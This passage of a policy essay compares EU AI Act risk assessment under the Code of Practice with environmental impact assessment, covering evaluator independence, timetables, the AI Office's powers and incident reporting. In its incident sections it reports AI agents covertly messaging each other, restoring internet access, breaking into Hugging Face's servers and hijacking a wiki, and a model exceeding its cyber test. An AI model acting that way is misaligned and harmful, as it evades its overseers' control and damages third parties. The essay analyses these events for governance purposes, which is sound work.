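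The first draft of the Code gave a public body a more direct role. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the draft called for independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final Code kept the requirement for expertise, but its Appendix 3.5 does not mention the AI Office as a tester. The EIA reform likewise kept its requirement for expertise but dropped accreditation, which would have created an official role in supplying it.

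### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover several of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them. METR mainly checked Anthropic's written argument, much as the Dutch commission checks an EIA report, so these reviews are not Appendix 3.5 evaluations. The Code does not require anyone outside the company and the AI Office to check such arguments.

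Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version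 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. This matters for an assessment regime because an argument that rests on limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have appeared under the same terms.

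The terms have since changed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require the redaction of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

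Two publications of 5 November show what greater access can achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

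METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But readers cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. They have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, so METR's own independence matters more.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

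METR's later findings suggest that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. They do not resolve the concern about authority, since a candid reviewer can still lose access. A separate problem is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Even a fully independent auditor would therefore have no accepted standard to apply.

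Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section in which the company's own model, Claude, reviews the misalignment assessment. The Code limits its definition of an independent external evaluator to natural and legal persons, so an AI model could not take that role.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

Governments also test models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) among those that tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June 2026.

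On 4 August, AISI published a report on its cyber tests of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases.

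Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI the model, although similar US organisations received access. It was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI.

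TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted at the time that Anthropic gave no public reason. UK officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. None of the reports offers evidence that AISI lost access because of its August findings, though the dates might suggest it. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the August incident.

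The Code would not have required Anthropic to choose AISI. A Signatory must use qualified independent evaluators for each risk unless an exception applies, and the US organisations might have met that requirement. Much still depends on the company's choice, because AISI needed Anthropic's agreement to see the model before release. A Dutch authority, by contrast, can send the motorway report to the commission even if the road agency objects.

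### Guarding against a favourable report

The Code is stricter than the EIA Directive about independence. It requires tests by people who do not depend on the company, while the directive would accept a report written entirely by the road agency's own staff. The directive relies more on scrutiny after the report is finished. The authority must examine it, and a local birdwatching group can count the lapwings itself and challenge the consultant's figures. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the company's cooperation, so the choice of evaluator has to provide much of the scrutiny that rival evidence provides for a motorway.

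AI evaluators also find it harder to stay commercially independent because they have only a few possible clients. An environmental consultancy that loses one client can look for work from other road agencies, wind-farm companies and ports. If an AI evaluator earns the same amount from each of five clients, one critical report could put a fifth of its income at risk.

Because there are few providers, however, a different arrangement would be easy to run. Providers could pay into a common fund, and the AI Office could use it to pay qualified evaluators whom the Office assigns. This would combine the Czech second opinion with the Gujarat payment system. Companies would have reasonable objections about trade secrets and about evaluators who lack the right expertise, so they might need a right to reject a proposed evaluator for stated reasons. The AI Office would also need enough evaluators to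 choose from, and the Code's exception currently covers companies that cannot find even one.

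## When the assessment is due and who decides

An AI company can release a model the same day it sends its report to the AI Office, but a road agency has to wait until a public authority has read its report, heard objections and decided whether the road may go ahead.

### A timetable for one model

The timetable below is for the company that settled its plan for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 10 January. It assumes that the company has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has never had a model in the systemic-risk class before, and wants to release this one on 1 September. It combines the time limits in the AI Act and the Code with assumptions about how long the rest of the work takes. It ignores public holidays and assumes that the company uses all the time it has.

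| Date | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Company notifies the Commission | AI Act: two weeks after it knows the model will cross the threshold |
| 21 February | Company confirms its Framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 28 February | AI Office has the unredacted Framework | Code: five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March to 31 May | Main training, with lighter tests along the way | Assumption |
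| 1 to 29 June | Public call for outside evaluators | Code's example: 20 business days |
| 29 June to 13 July | Company chooses evaluators and agrees contracts | Assumption |
| 13 July to 10 August | Outside evaluators test the model | Code: at least 20 business days for most risks |
| 31 August | Company finishes the full assessment and decides to proceed | Code: before release |
| 1 September | Release; AI Office has the Model Report | Code: by the time of release |
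| 22 September | Latest date for a delayed Model Report | Code: 15 business days after release |

In this example, the company has to set its limits on acceptable risk before training begins, when it does not yet know what the model will be able to do.

The Code also requires the company to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, which matters when a model crosses the compute threshold late. Suppose extra fine-tuning takes a different model over the threshold on 1 August. The company notifies the Commission that day and plans to release the model on 20 August. The deadline of four weeks from notification would fall on 29 August, but the company must confirm its Framework by 6 August. Finding evaluators and completing their tests would also take eight weeks. Unless the company started that work earlier or the model compares well with a safe reference model, it will have to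 postpone the release.

During training, the company runs the lighter tests at trigger points set in its Framework, such as a certain amount of compute or a new stage of development. These tests can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the model's hacking score jumps halfway through training, the company must look more closely and may need to do the full assessment early.

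The Code requires the full assessment "at least before" release, so the company could use the model internally all summer without finishing the assessment. During that time, it could judge the risks acceptable based largely on the lighter tests.

### A report that may arrive after the release

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a Signatory creates its Model Report before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.7, it has until release to give the AI Office access to the report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A Signatory can therefore meet this deadline and still leave the Office no time to read the report before release.

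Measure 7.7 also lets a Signatory delay the full report by up to 15 business days "to facilitate the placing on the market". The Signatory can do this only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the full test results, the samples of the model's outputs and the outside evaluators' reports.

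If the company in the hospital example used this delay, the Office would learn at launch that the company expected €6 million of extra damage a year and why it considered that acceptable. The company could send the test records behind the figure three weeks later.

Commitment 7 and Measure 7.7 are compatible if Commitment 7 concerns writing the report and Measure 7.7 concerns sending it. But a company with a finished report has little reason to send an interim one. The delay in sending is most useful to a company that is still writing its report, and on a strict reading of Commitment 7, that company should not yet release its model. A more lenient reading is that the company has drafted the report but is waiting for its managers to approve it.

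Under either reading, the company must complete the assessment and decide that the risks are acceptable before it releases the model. But a company that writes up its evidence after the launch may be reluctant to record doubts about a product that customers are already using. The Code also does not explain how the Office should judge good faith, or what a company should do if the Office has not answered by the day of release.

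### A timetable for a ski lift

The ski lift from the screening discussion is a better comparison here than the motorway because it goes through every step. The timetable again mixes legal limits with assumptions, and a real assessment could be much shorter or longer.

| Date | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January, year 1 | Developer sends the authority full information about the lift | Developer's choice |
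| 10 April | Authority decides that the lift needs an assessment | Directive: at most 90 days, except in exceptional cases |
| 22 May | Authority gives the scoping opinion that the developer requested | Assumption |
| 1 June, year 2 | Developer submits the EIA report after a year of surveys | Assumption |
| 1 June to 1 July | Public comments on the report | Directive: at least 30 days |
| September | Authority finishes its examination, including any missing information it asked for | Assumption |
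| 1 October | Authority issues its reasoned conclusion and its decision on consent | Directive: a "reasonable period of time" |

The European Union's directive sets a length for only two of these intervals. The 90-day limit protects the developer from delays by the authority, and the 30-day minimum keeps the authority from rushing the public. The AI timetable specifies more deadlines and working periods, but they all apply to the company. The AI Office has no deadline for responding, and nobody outside the company is guaranteed any time between the finished report and the release.

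The directive also requires the authority to be satisfied, when it grants consent, that its reasoned conclusion is still up to date. Member States may set a period after which a conclusion expires. If a dispute over land delayed the ski lift for five years, the authority might need new wildlife surveys before it could approve the project.

### What consent decides

The authority cannot consent to the ski lift until the assessment is complete, and work cannot lawfully begin without that consent. Member States can exempt projects whose sole purpose is defence or the response to a civil emergency. In other exceptional cases, they can exempt a specific project if an assessment would defeat the project's purpose. The Member State must then consider another form of assessment, publish its reasons and explain them to the Commission before the authority grants consent. By comparison, a company that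 sends its Model Report late has to satisfy only the AI Office, and the Code does not require anyone to tell the public about the delay.

Consent does not mean that a project is harmless. Even if the authority concludes that the lift would destroy four of the six places in the forest where a rare grouse breeds, it can take that into account and still approve the lift because the village needs the jobs. No article of the directive obliges it to refuse. (A separate law, the Habitats Directive, is stricter about protected sites. There, an authority can normally approve a project only if it has established that the project will not harm the integrity of the site, with an exception for overriding public interests.)

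If the authority approves the lift, it must publish its finding about the grouse, its main reasons and a summary of the comments it received, and explain how it dealt with those comments. Local residents can then see that the authority knew about the damage and accepted it. This makes it harder for a mayor who promised to protect the forest to claim ignorance.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is the company's own justification in the Model Report, where it must also disclose whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. In its Framework, the company must describe any process by which outsiders, including governments, can influence such decisions. A company could therefore promise to wait for the AI Office's opinion before each release, but the Code does not require this.

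The most important consequence of requiring consent is that a project cannot go ahead while the regulator does nothing. If the environmental authority is short of staff, the ski lift is delayed and the developer bears the cost. A company does not need the AI Office's consent, so it can release its model on schedule even when the Office is short of staff, and the public is exposed to any risk the Office would have found.

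### What the AI Office can do with a report

Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to make its own finding on a Model Report. The Office can ask for detailed records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards, or use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Martino Lena notes that these include the power to evaluate the model, under Article 92. If the Office does not react, that does not count as approval, and it can still investigate later.

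It is less clear whether the Office can test a model before release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", but Article 92 does not mention release. It allows an evaluation either to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

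The argument for using the power to check compliance early is that it should cover the whole period in which the company has to comply, and the company already has duties at that stage. It must notify the Commission before training, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. A company could cite both to keep inspectors away.

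The case for the Office acting before a model's release seems stronger when a company has notified the Commission of the model and plans to sell it. Otherwise the Office could not check until after the release whether the company had met its duty to assess the model beforehand. But a company could contest such early action, and a legal dispute might easily last longer than the weeks before a launch.

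Timing is a practical obstacle even if the power exists. In the example, the Office has the notification from January and the Framework from February, but the model is not final until the summer. To test it before 1 September, the Office would have to ask for documents and access in June or July, without waiting for the Model Report. The early notification gives it more than seven months to plan this.

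### The people available to check

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The figures do not necessarily conflict, since the first is the size of a unit and the second is an increase in the Office's staff.

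A rough calculation shows what 36 people could do. Suppose ten providers each release six models a year, and each member of the unit works 220 days:

(36 × 220) / (10 × 6) = 132 working days per model

That is about six people for a month, if the unit did nothing else. They could read a Model Report closely, question the company and repeat some of the tests, but not the whole assessment, because a month is roughly the Code's minimum for testing one risk and there are at least four risks to test. Releases would also be spread unevenly through the year.

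The Office has struggled to recruit. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, in autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff in total but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Recruits had to be European citizens, and hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone.

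Britain has an advantage in hiring experts but may not keep them. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing firm EquiStamp, described British officials leaving for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

Because the EIA Directive requires sufficient expertise, a small mountain district with no wildlife biologist must hire one or ask a national agency before it decides on the ski lift. The AI Act gives the Commission a general task of developing expertise through the AI Office but does not tie that task to any particular report, so a model can go on sale even if nobody at the Office can judge the evidence on biological weapons.

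### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposes involving public officials much earlier. Under the proposal, a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would join companies' work during development and testing. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team could assess risks and intervene where necessary, even by slowing or stopping the development of models it considered risky.

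Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made similar proposals in an essay, such as involving independent experts in development and testing. But Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

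FAST would solve the problem of the late report, because its members would see the test results as they came in. They could ask for another experiment while the company still had time to run it. An environmental authority, by contrast, usually sees the surveys only after the consultant has finished them.

Under the proposal, however, a company could continue unless FAST stopped it, whereas the ski-lift developer must wait for consent. The proposal would therefore depend on FAST's members noticing a problem and being willing to halt an expensive project run by people they work beside every day. Gyges's objection that METR is too close to Anthropic would apply here too, although public officials' salaries and legal mandate would not depend on the company.

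Staffing would also be difficult. Placing four experts in each of ten companies would take 40 people, more than the whole evaluation unit had in July. The EU would need a clear legal basis too, because it is unclear what powers the Office currently has before a model is released.

### Whether release should require approval

Speed is one argument for letting companies release models without approval. A motorway takes years to build and lasts for decades, so a few months of review add little delay, but an AI company may replace a model within months. If approval took 90 days and the company produced a new version every two months, it would already have a newer version by the time the Office approved the last one. Some of the new versions would be safer than the old ones, and waiting for approval would delay those too.

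A shortage of experts makes the problem worse, because an approval system with too few of them either delays harmless models or approves reports that nobody has examined properly. Approving unexamined reports might be worse than requiring no approval, because the company could cite the official decision if something went wrong. Under the present rules, the company is clearly responsible for its choice.

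A model that runs on the company's own computers is also easier to withdraw than a motorway. If the AI Office finds a serious problem a week after release, the company can shut off access within hours. Checking such a model after release is therefore more reasonable than checking a road through a wetland after it is built.

That reasoning fails when the company publishes the model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. It is also weaker for harms that happen quickly. Criminals could use a new model against hospitals in its first week, before the Office had finished reading the report or, under Measure 7.7, had received all of it. And the company deciding whether the risk is acceptable may lose customers to a competitor if it waits.

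Governments have become less willing to leave testing to companies. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing would not necessarily require approval, because a company could be obliged to test its model and still make the final decision itself.

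The EU already uses a procedure between free release and full consent for large mergers. Companies must notify the Commission and wait. If the Commission does not act within its first review period, normally 25 working days, the merger can go ahead. A similar rule for AI would give the Office time to read each Model Report without letting a backlog block releases indefinitely. In the example, the rule would delay the launch from 1 September to early October. The EU could limit the waiting period to models that reach a new risk tier or whose parameters the company intends to publish, so that minor updates would not have to wait.

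## Monitoring, updates and incidents after the assessment

An authority that approves a road and a company that releases a model both act on a forecast before they can know whether it is right. Someone has to check the forecast later, and a simple measurement, such as a count of the birds near the road, may not be enough.

In the wetland that was already drying out, ecologists expected the 200 pairs of lapwings to fall to 110 in ten years with the road, and to 150 without it. If both declines are steady, the forecasts for year five are 155 and 175 pairs, so the road should have caused the loss of 20 pairs by then. Suppose the road agency counts only 130 pairs after five years. The road may be doing more damage than expected, or the wetland may be drying faster. Comparison with a similar wetland with no road nearby would help to distinguish these explanations. If its lapwings have declined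 at the rate expected without the road, the road has caused the loss of about 45 pairs, more than twice the forecast.

### Monitoring a finished road

Since the 2014 reform, Article 8a of the EU's EIA Directive has required Member States to set procedures for monitoring significant adverse effects. The development consent must include monitoring measures "where appropriate". The type and duration of monitoring must be proportionate to the project and its effects, so the agency might have to count lapwings for ten years but measure noise for only one. Member States must also ensure that the developer carries out the measures it promised, such as wildlife crossings.

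The directive does not specify what happens if the damage exceeds the forecast. Monitoring follows the conditions in the consent and does not by itself reopen the consent. An authority can prepare for this by adding a condition, for example that the agency must raise the wetland's water level if the count falls below 140 pairs. Without such a condition, or a power in national law, the count of 130 may have no effect. The directive can require a new assessment if the agency later wants to widen the road, but not because the existing road did more damage than forecast.

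The EIA Directive does not require anyone to collect monitoring results across the EU. Every six years, Member States send the Commission any figures they have on the number, duration and cost of assessments, but these do not cover monitoring. Researchers who want to know whether forecasts were accurate have to investigate each project separately.

### Monitoring a model on the market

Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a Signatory monitors its model from release until it withdraws it from the market. It gathers information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects to find out whether any systemic risk has become unacceptable. If the Signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The Code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of malware collections and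 public forums, and logging that protects users' privacy.

In the hospital example, the company expected its safeguards to block 80% of attempts to misuse the model. Suppose it finds a new jailbreak on a criminal forum and works out that the safeguards now block only 45%. The model then helps with 110 of the 200 attempts a year, and the expected extra damage rises from €6 million to €16.5 million. This is still below the company's limit of €20 million before any safety margin. But the company's Model Report said its justification would fail if users got past the safeguards in more than half of attempts, so the company must update the report.

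Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Besides a failed condition like this one, its examples are:

- a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour, for instance through further training or new tools
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
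- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were misleading, or much better test methods

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish updating the report after it learns of the problem. The rule is stricter when the company causes the change itself. For example, if connecting the model to hacking software would materially undermine the case for accepting the risk, the company must complete a new full assessment and update the report before it offers that connection to customers. If criminals make the connection instead, the company can keep selling the model while it updates the report, unless the risk has become unacceptable.

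A Signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. For a model released on 1 September, the first update is due by 1 March. The company can skip it in any of these cases:

- The model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
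- The model compares well with a safe reference model for every identified risk.

A company that plans to launch a successor on 20 March can therefore skip the March update, and the Code does not specify what happens if the launch is delayed. Once the successor is on sale, the older model may no longer be among the company's most capable, so the six-monthly updates can end even if millions of people still use the older model. The other grounds for an update still apply.

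### Deadlines for serious incidents

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines for Article 55's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines run from the day the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model directly or indirectly caused the harm is enough to start them.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
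| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the Commission has also published a reporting template.

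As written, these rules are stronger than Article 8a in the most important respect, because they require the company to respond to adverse findings. It has to revisit its case for the model and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

One advantage of the EIA Directive is that the authority can decide what the road agency must measure and write it into a binding consent, whereas a Signatory chooses its own monitoring methods. Outsiders can also check the agency's count, but most evidence of how people use a commercial AI model is in its provider's private records. If the provider has published the model's parameters, it has no record of much of the use.

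### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI was using a set of difficult tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to see the models' full ability, and the test environment gave them no direct access to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer, found ways to use an internal software store to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people leading the response to an outage in early July did not know about the messages. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing.

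By 8 July, the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. On 11 July, while looking for solutions to the test, they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in.

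Most of the activity came from an internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release". A week later it clarified that it had never intended to release that model.

OpenAI has signed the Code, whose five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches starts when the company notices the breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so if that deadline applied, the first report was due by 25 July, two weeks after the break-in.

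### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, but OpenAI filed no formal report on that earlier incident. The company said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there.

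News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report but would not give its date. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

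Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement supports the first point. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, points out that this model was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. The version involved had reduced safeguards, but this makes little difference because the Code generally treats versions with few safeguards as part of the same model.

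Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes instead that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That argument fits the research model much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be a serious obstacle to requiring a report if the next incident involved only unreleased models.

There are two main replies. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers plainly affect the real world. A company could answer that it planned a closed test and never chose to test in the real world. The second is that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that this was possible and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of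 the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. This reading is easier to accept when a company uses an unreleased model to run a service for customers than when it only tests the model.

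An incident may also go unreported because it caused too little harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights rules. It does not list cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that a break-in with little damage is not a serious incident. The takeover of the wiki is even harder to classify, since nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. The Code requires Signatories to consider near misses when they update their Model Reports, but sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. In practice, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

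### Harm before release

In the timetable for the 1 September launch, the company finished its full assessment on 31 August. An assessment timed like that would have come too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face, which happened during the kind of test such an assessment requires. Testing a model that is good at hacking, often with few safeguards in place, carries risks, unlike counting lapwings for an environmental impact assessment, which does not endanger the wetland.

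Some of the Code's duties apply before release. Signatories must run the lighter tests during development and judge a model's risks acceptable before they develop it further or use it themselves. They must also protect its parameters against theft, including by the model itself, and track serious incidents from development onwards. A Signatory that followed these rules closely would have investigated the unauthorised internet access in May before running hacking tests in July.

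But a company could argue that the Act's research exclusions exempt a model it never intends to sell from all of these duties. Such a model also has no release date, so its Model Report would never be due and post-market monitoring would never begin. An incident could still require the company to update its report on a similar model already on sale.

Under the EIA Directive, by contrast, a large chemical plant built mainly to test a new process, and used for no more than two years, moves from the list of projects that always need an assessment to the list of projects that need screening. It still needs screening even if the company never sells what it makes. Test benches for engines, turbines and reactors are also on the screening list. Küsters draws a similar comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as normal operations.

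A similar rule for AI could require a short assessment before a company tests a model with strong hacking abilities and reduced safeguards. The company would have to explain which outside systems the model might reach, how it would notice an escape and who could stop the test. The assessment need not take as long as an outside evaluation, and the company could reuse much of it for later tests in the same environment. But the EU might first have to amend Article 2(8) to apply the rule to models that a company never intends to release.

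## Public participation and confidentiality

Outside researchers discovered the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on the German-language wiki. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a risk assessment before any harm occurs, if they can read it. People who live near a planned ski lift have a right to read its EIA report and comment before the authority decides, but people whom a new AI model might harm have no right to see its Model Report.

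### The Aarhus rights in environmental assessment

The residents' rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 United Nations treaty that the EU joined in 2005. It gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions, and to go to court, for example when an authority denies them information or participation. Under Directive 2003/4/EC, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. The EIA Directive, which the EU amended in 2003 to match the Convention, covers participation in decisions about projects.

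Article 6 of the European Union's EIA Directive requires that the public be informed early, both online and through public notices or other suitable means. For the ski lift, the notice must mention the application and the assessment, the kinds of decision the authority could make, where to read the documents, and how and when to comment. The "public concerned" includes anyone who is likely to be affected by the decision or has an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national legal requirements automatically count as having an interest.

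These people can read the whole EIA report, including its non-technical summary, and the main reports and advice that the authority has already received. Suppose a local hunter reads that the consultants found six places where the rare grouse breeds, and knows of a seventh on a slope they never visited. The hunter has at least 30 days to tell the authority, which can ask the developer for the missing information. The authority must take the comments into account under Article 8, and must explain how it did so in the reasons it publishes under Article 9, whether it approves or refuses the lift.

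In *Flausch* (C-280/18, 2019), residents of the Greek island of Ios objected to a tourist resort after the authorities had run the consultation from regional offices on another island, Syros. The Court of Justice held that the directive prohibits such an arrangement if it prevents the people concerned from participating effectively. However, a Member State may exempt a project from public consultation if the national parliament approves it by a specific act and the procedure still meets the directive's objectives.

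Article 10 preserves national rules on commercial secrets, intellectual property and the public interest, subject to the directive on environmental information. That directive requires authorities to interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly and to release any information they can separate from the confidential part. They cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions. A paint factory can therefore keep its recipe secret, but its neighbours can find out which solvents it emits. Authorities can also withhold the location of rare species, so the grouse report could disclose that the lift would destroy four breeding places without revealing their location to poachers.

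### What the AI Office keeps confidential

A Signatory may have to redact its Model Report to comply with the national security laws of a country outside the EU. For example, an American company might have to withhold details of nuclear weapons risk from the Office because much of the relevant knowledge is classified in the United States.

Article 55(3) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the information that providers supply. Those rules require the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, source code, the effectiveness of its inspections, and public and national security. They also allow it to request only the data it strictly needs.

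Article 78 protects these interests, but it does not make every sentence of a Model Report secret. A statement that the company tested for four risks is hardly a trade secret if the company has already published it on its website. The article also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, so the Office could still tell hospitals if a Model Report revealed a flaw in their software that they urgently needed to repair.

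### What the public can read

Under Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Models that compare well with a safe reference model need no summary.

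The Signatory makes the first judgement about what is necessary. Publication can improve the assessment because outsiders often know things that the company does not. In the hospital example, the company put the average cost of a successful attack at €5 million. A hospital association that saw this figure might point out that it leaves out the patients whom ambulances had to take elsewhere. The Signatory could still argue that publication adds nothing to the assessment once the AI Office has the full report, but the Code's recitals support a broad reading of "necessary" because they recognise the value of involving experts and lay representatives in understanding a model's effects.

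Even on that reading, Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for the summary and does not require the company to use plain language or invite comments.

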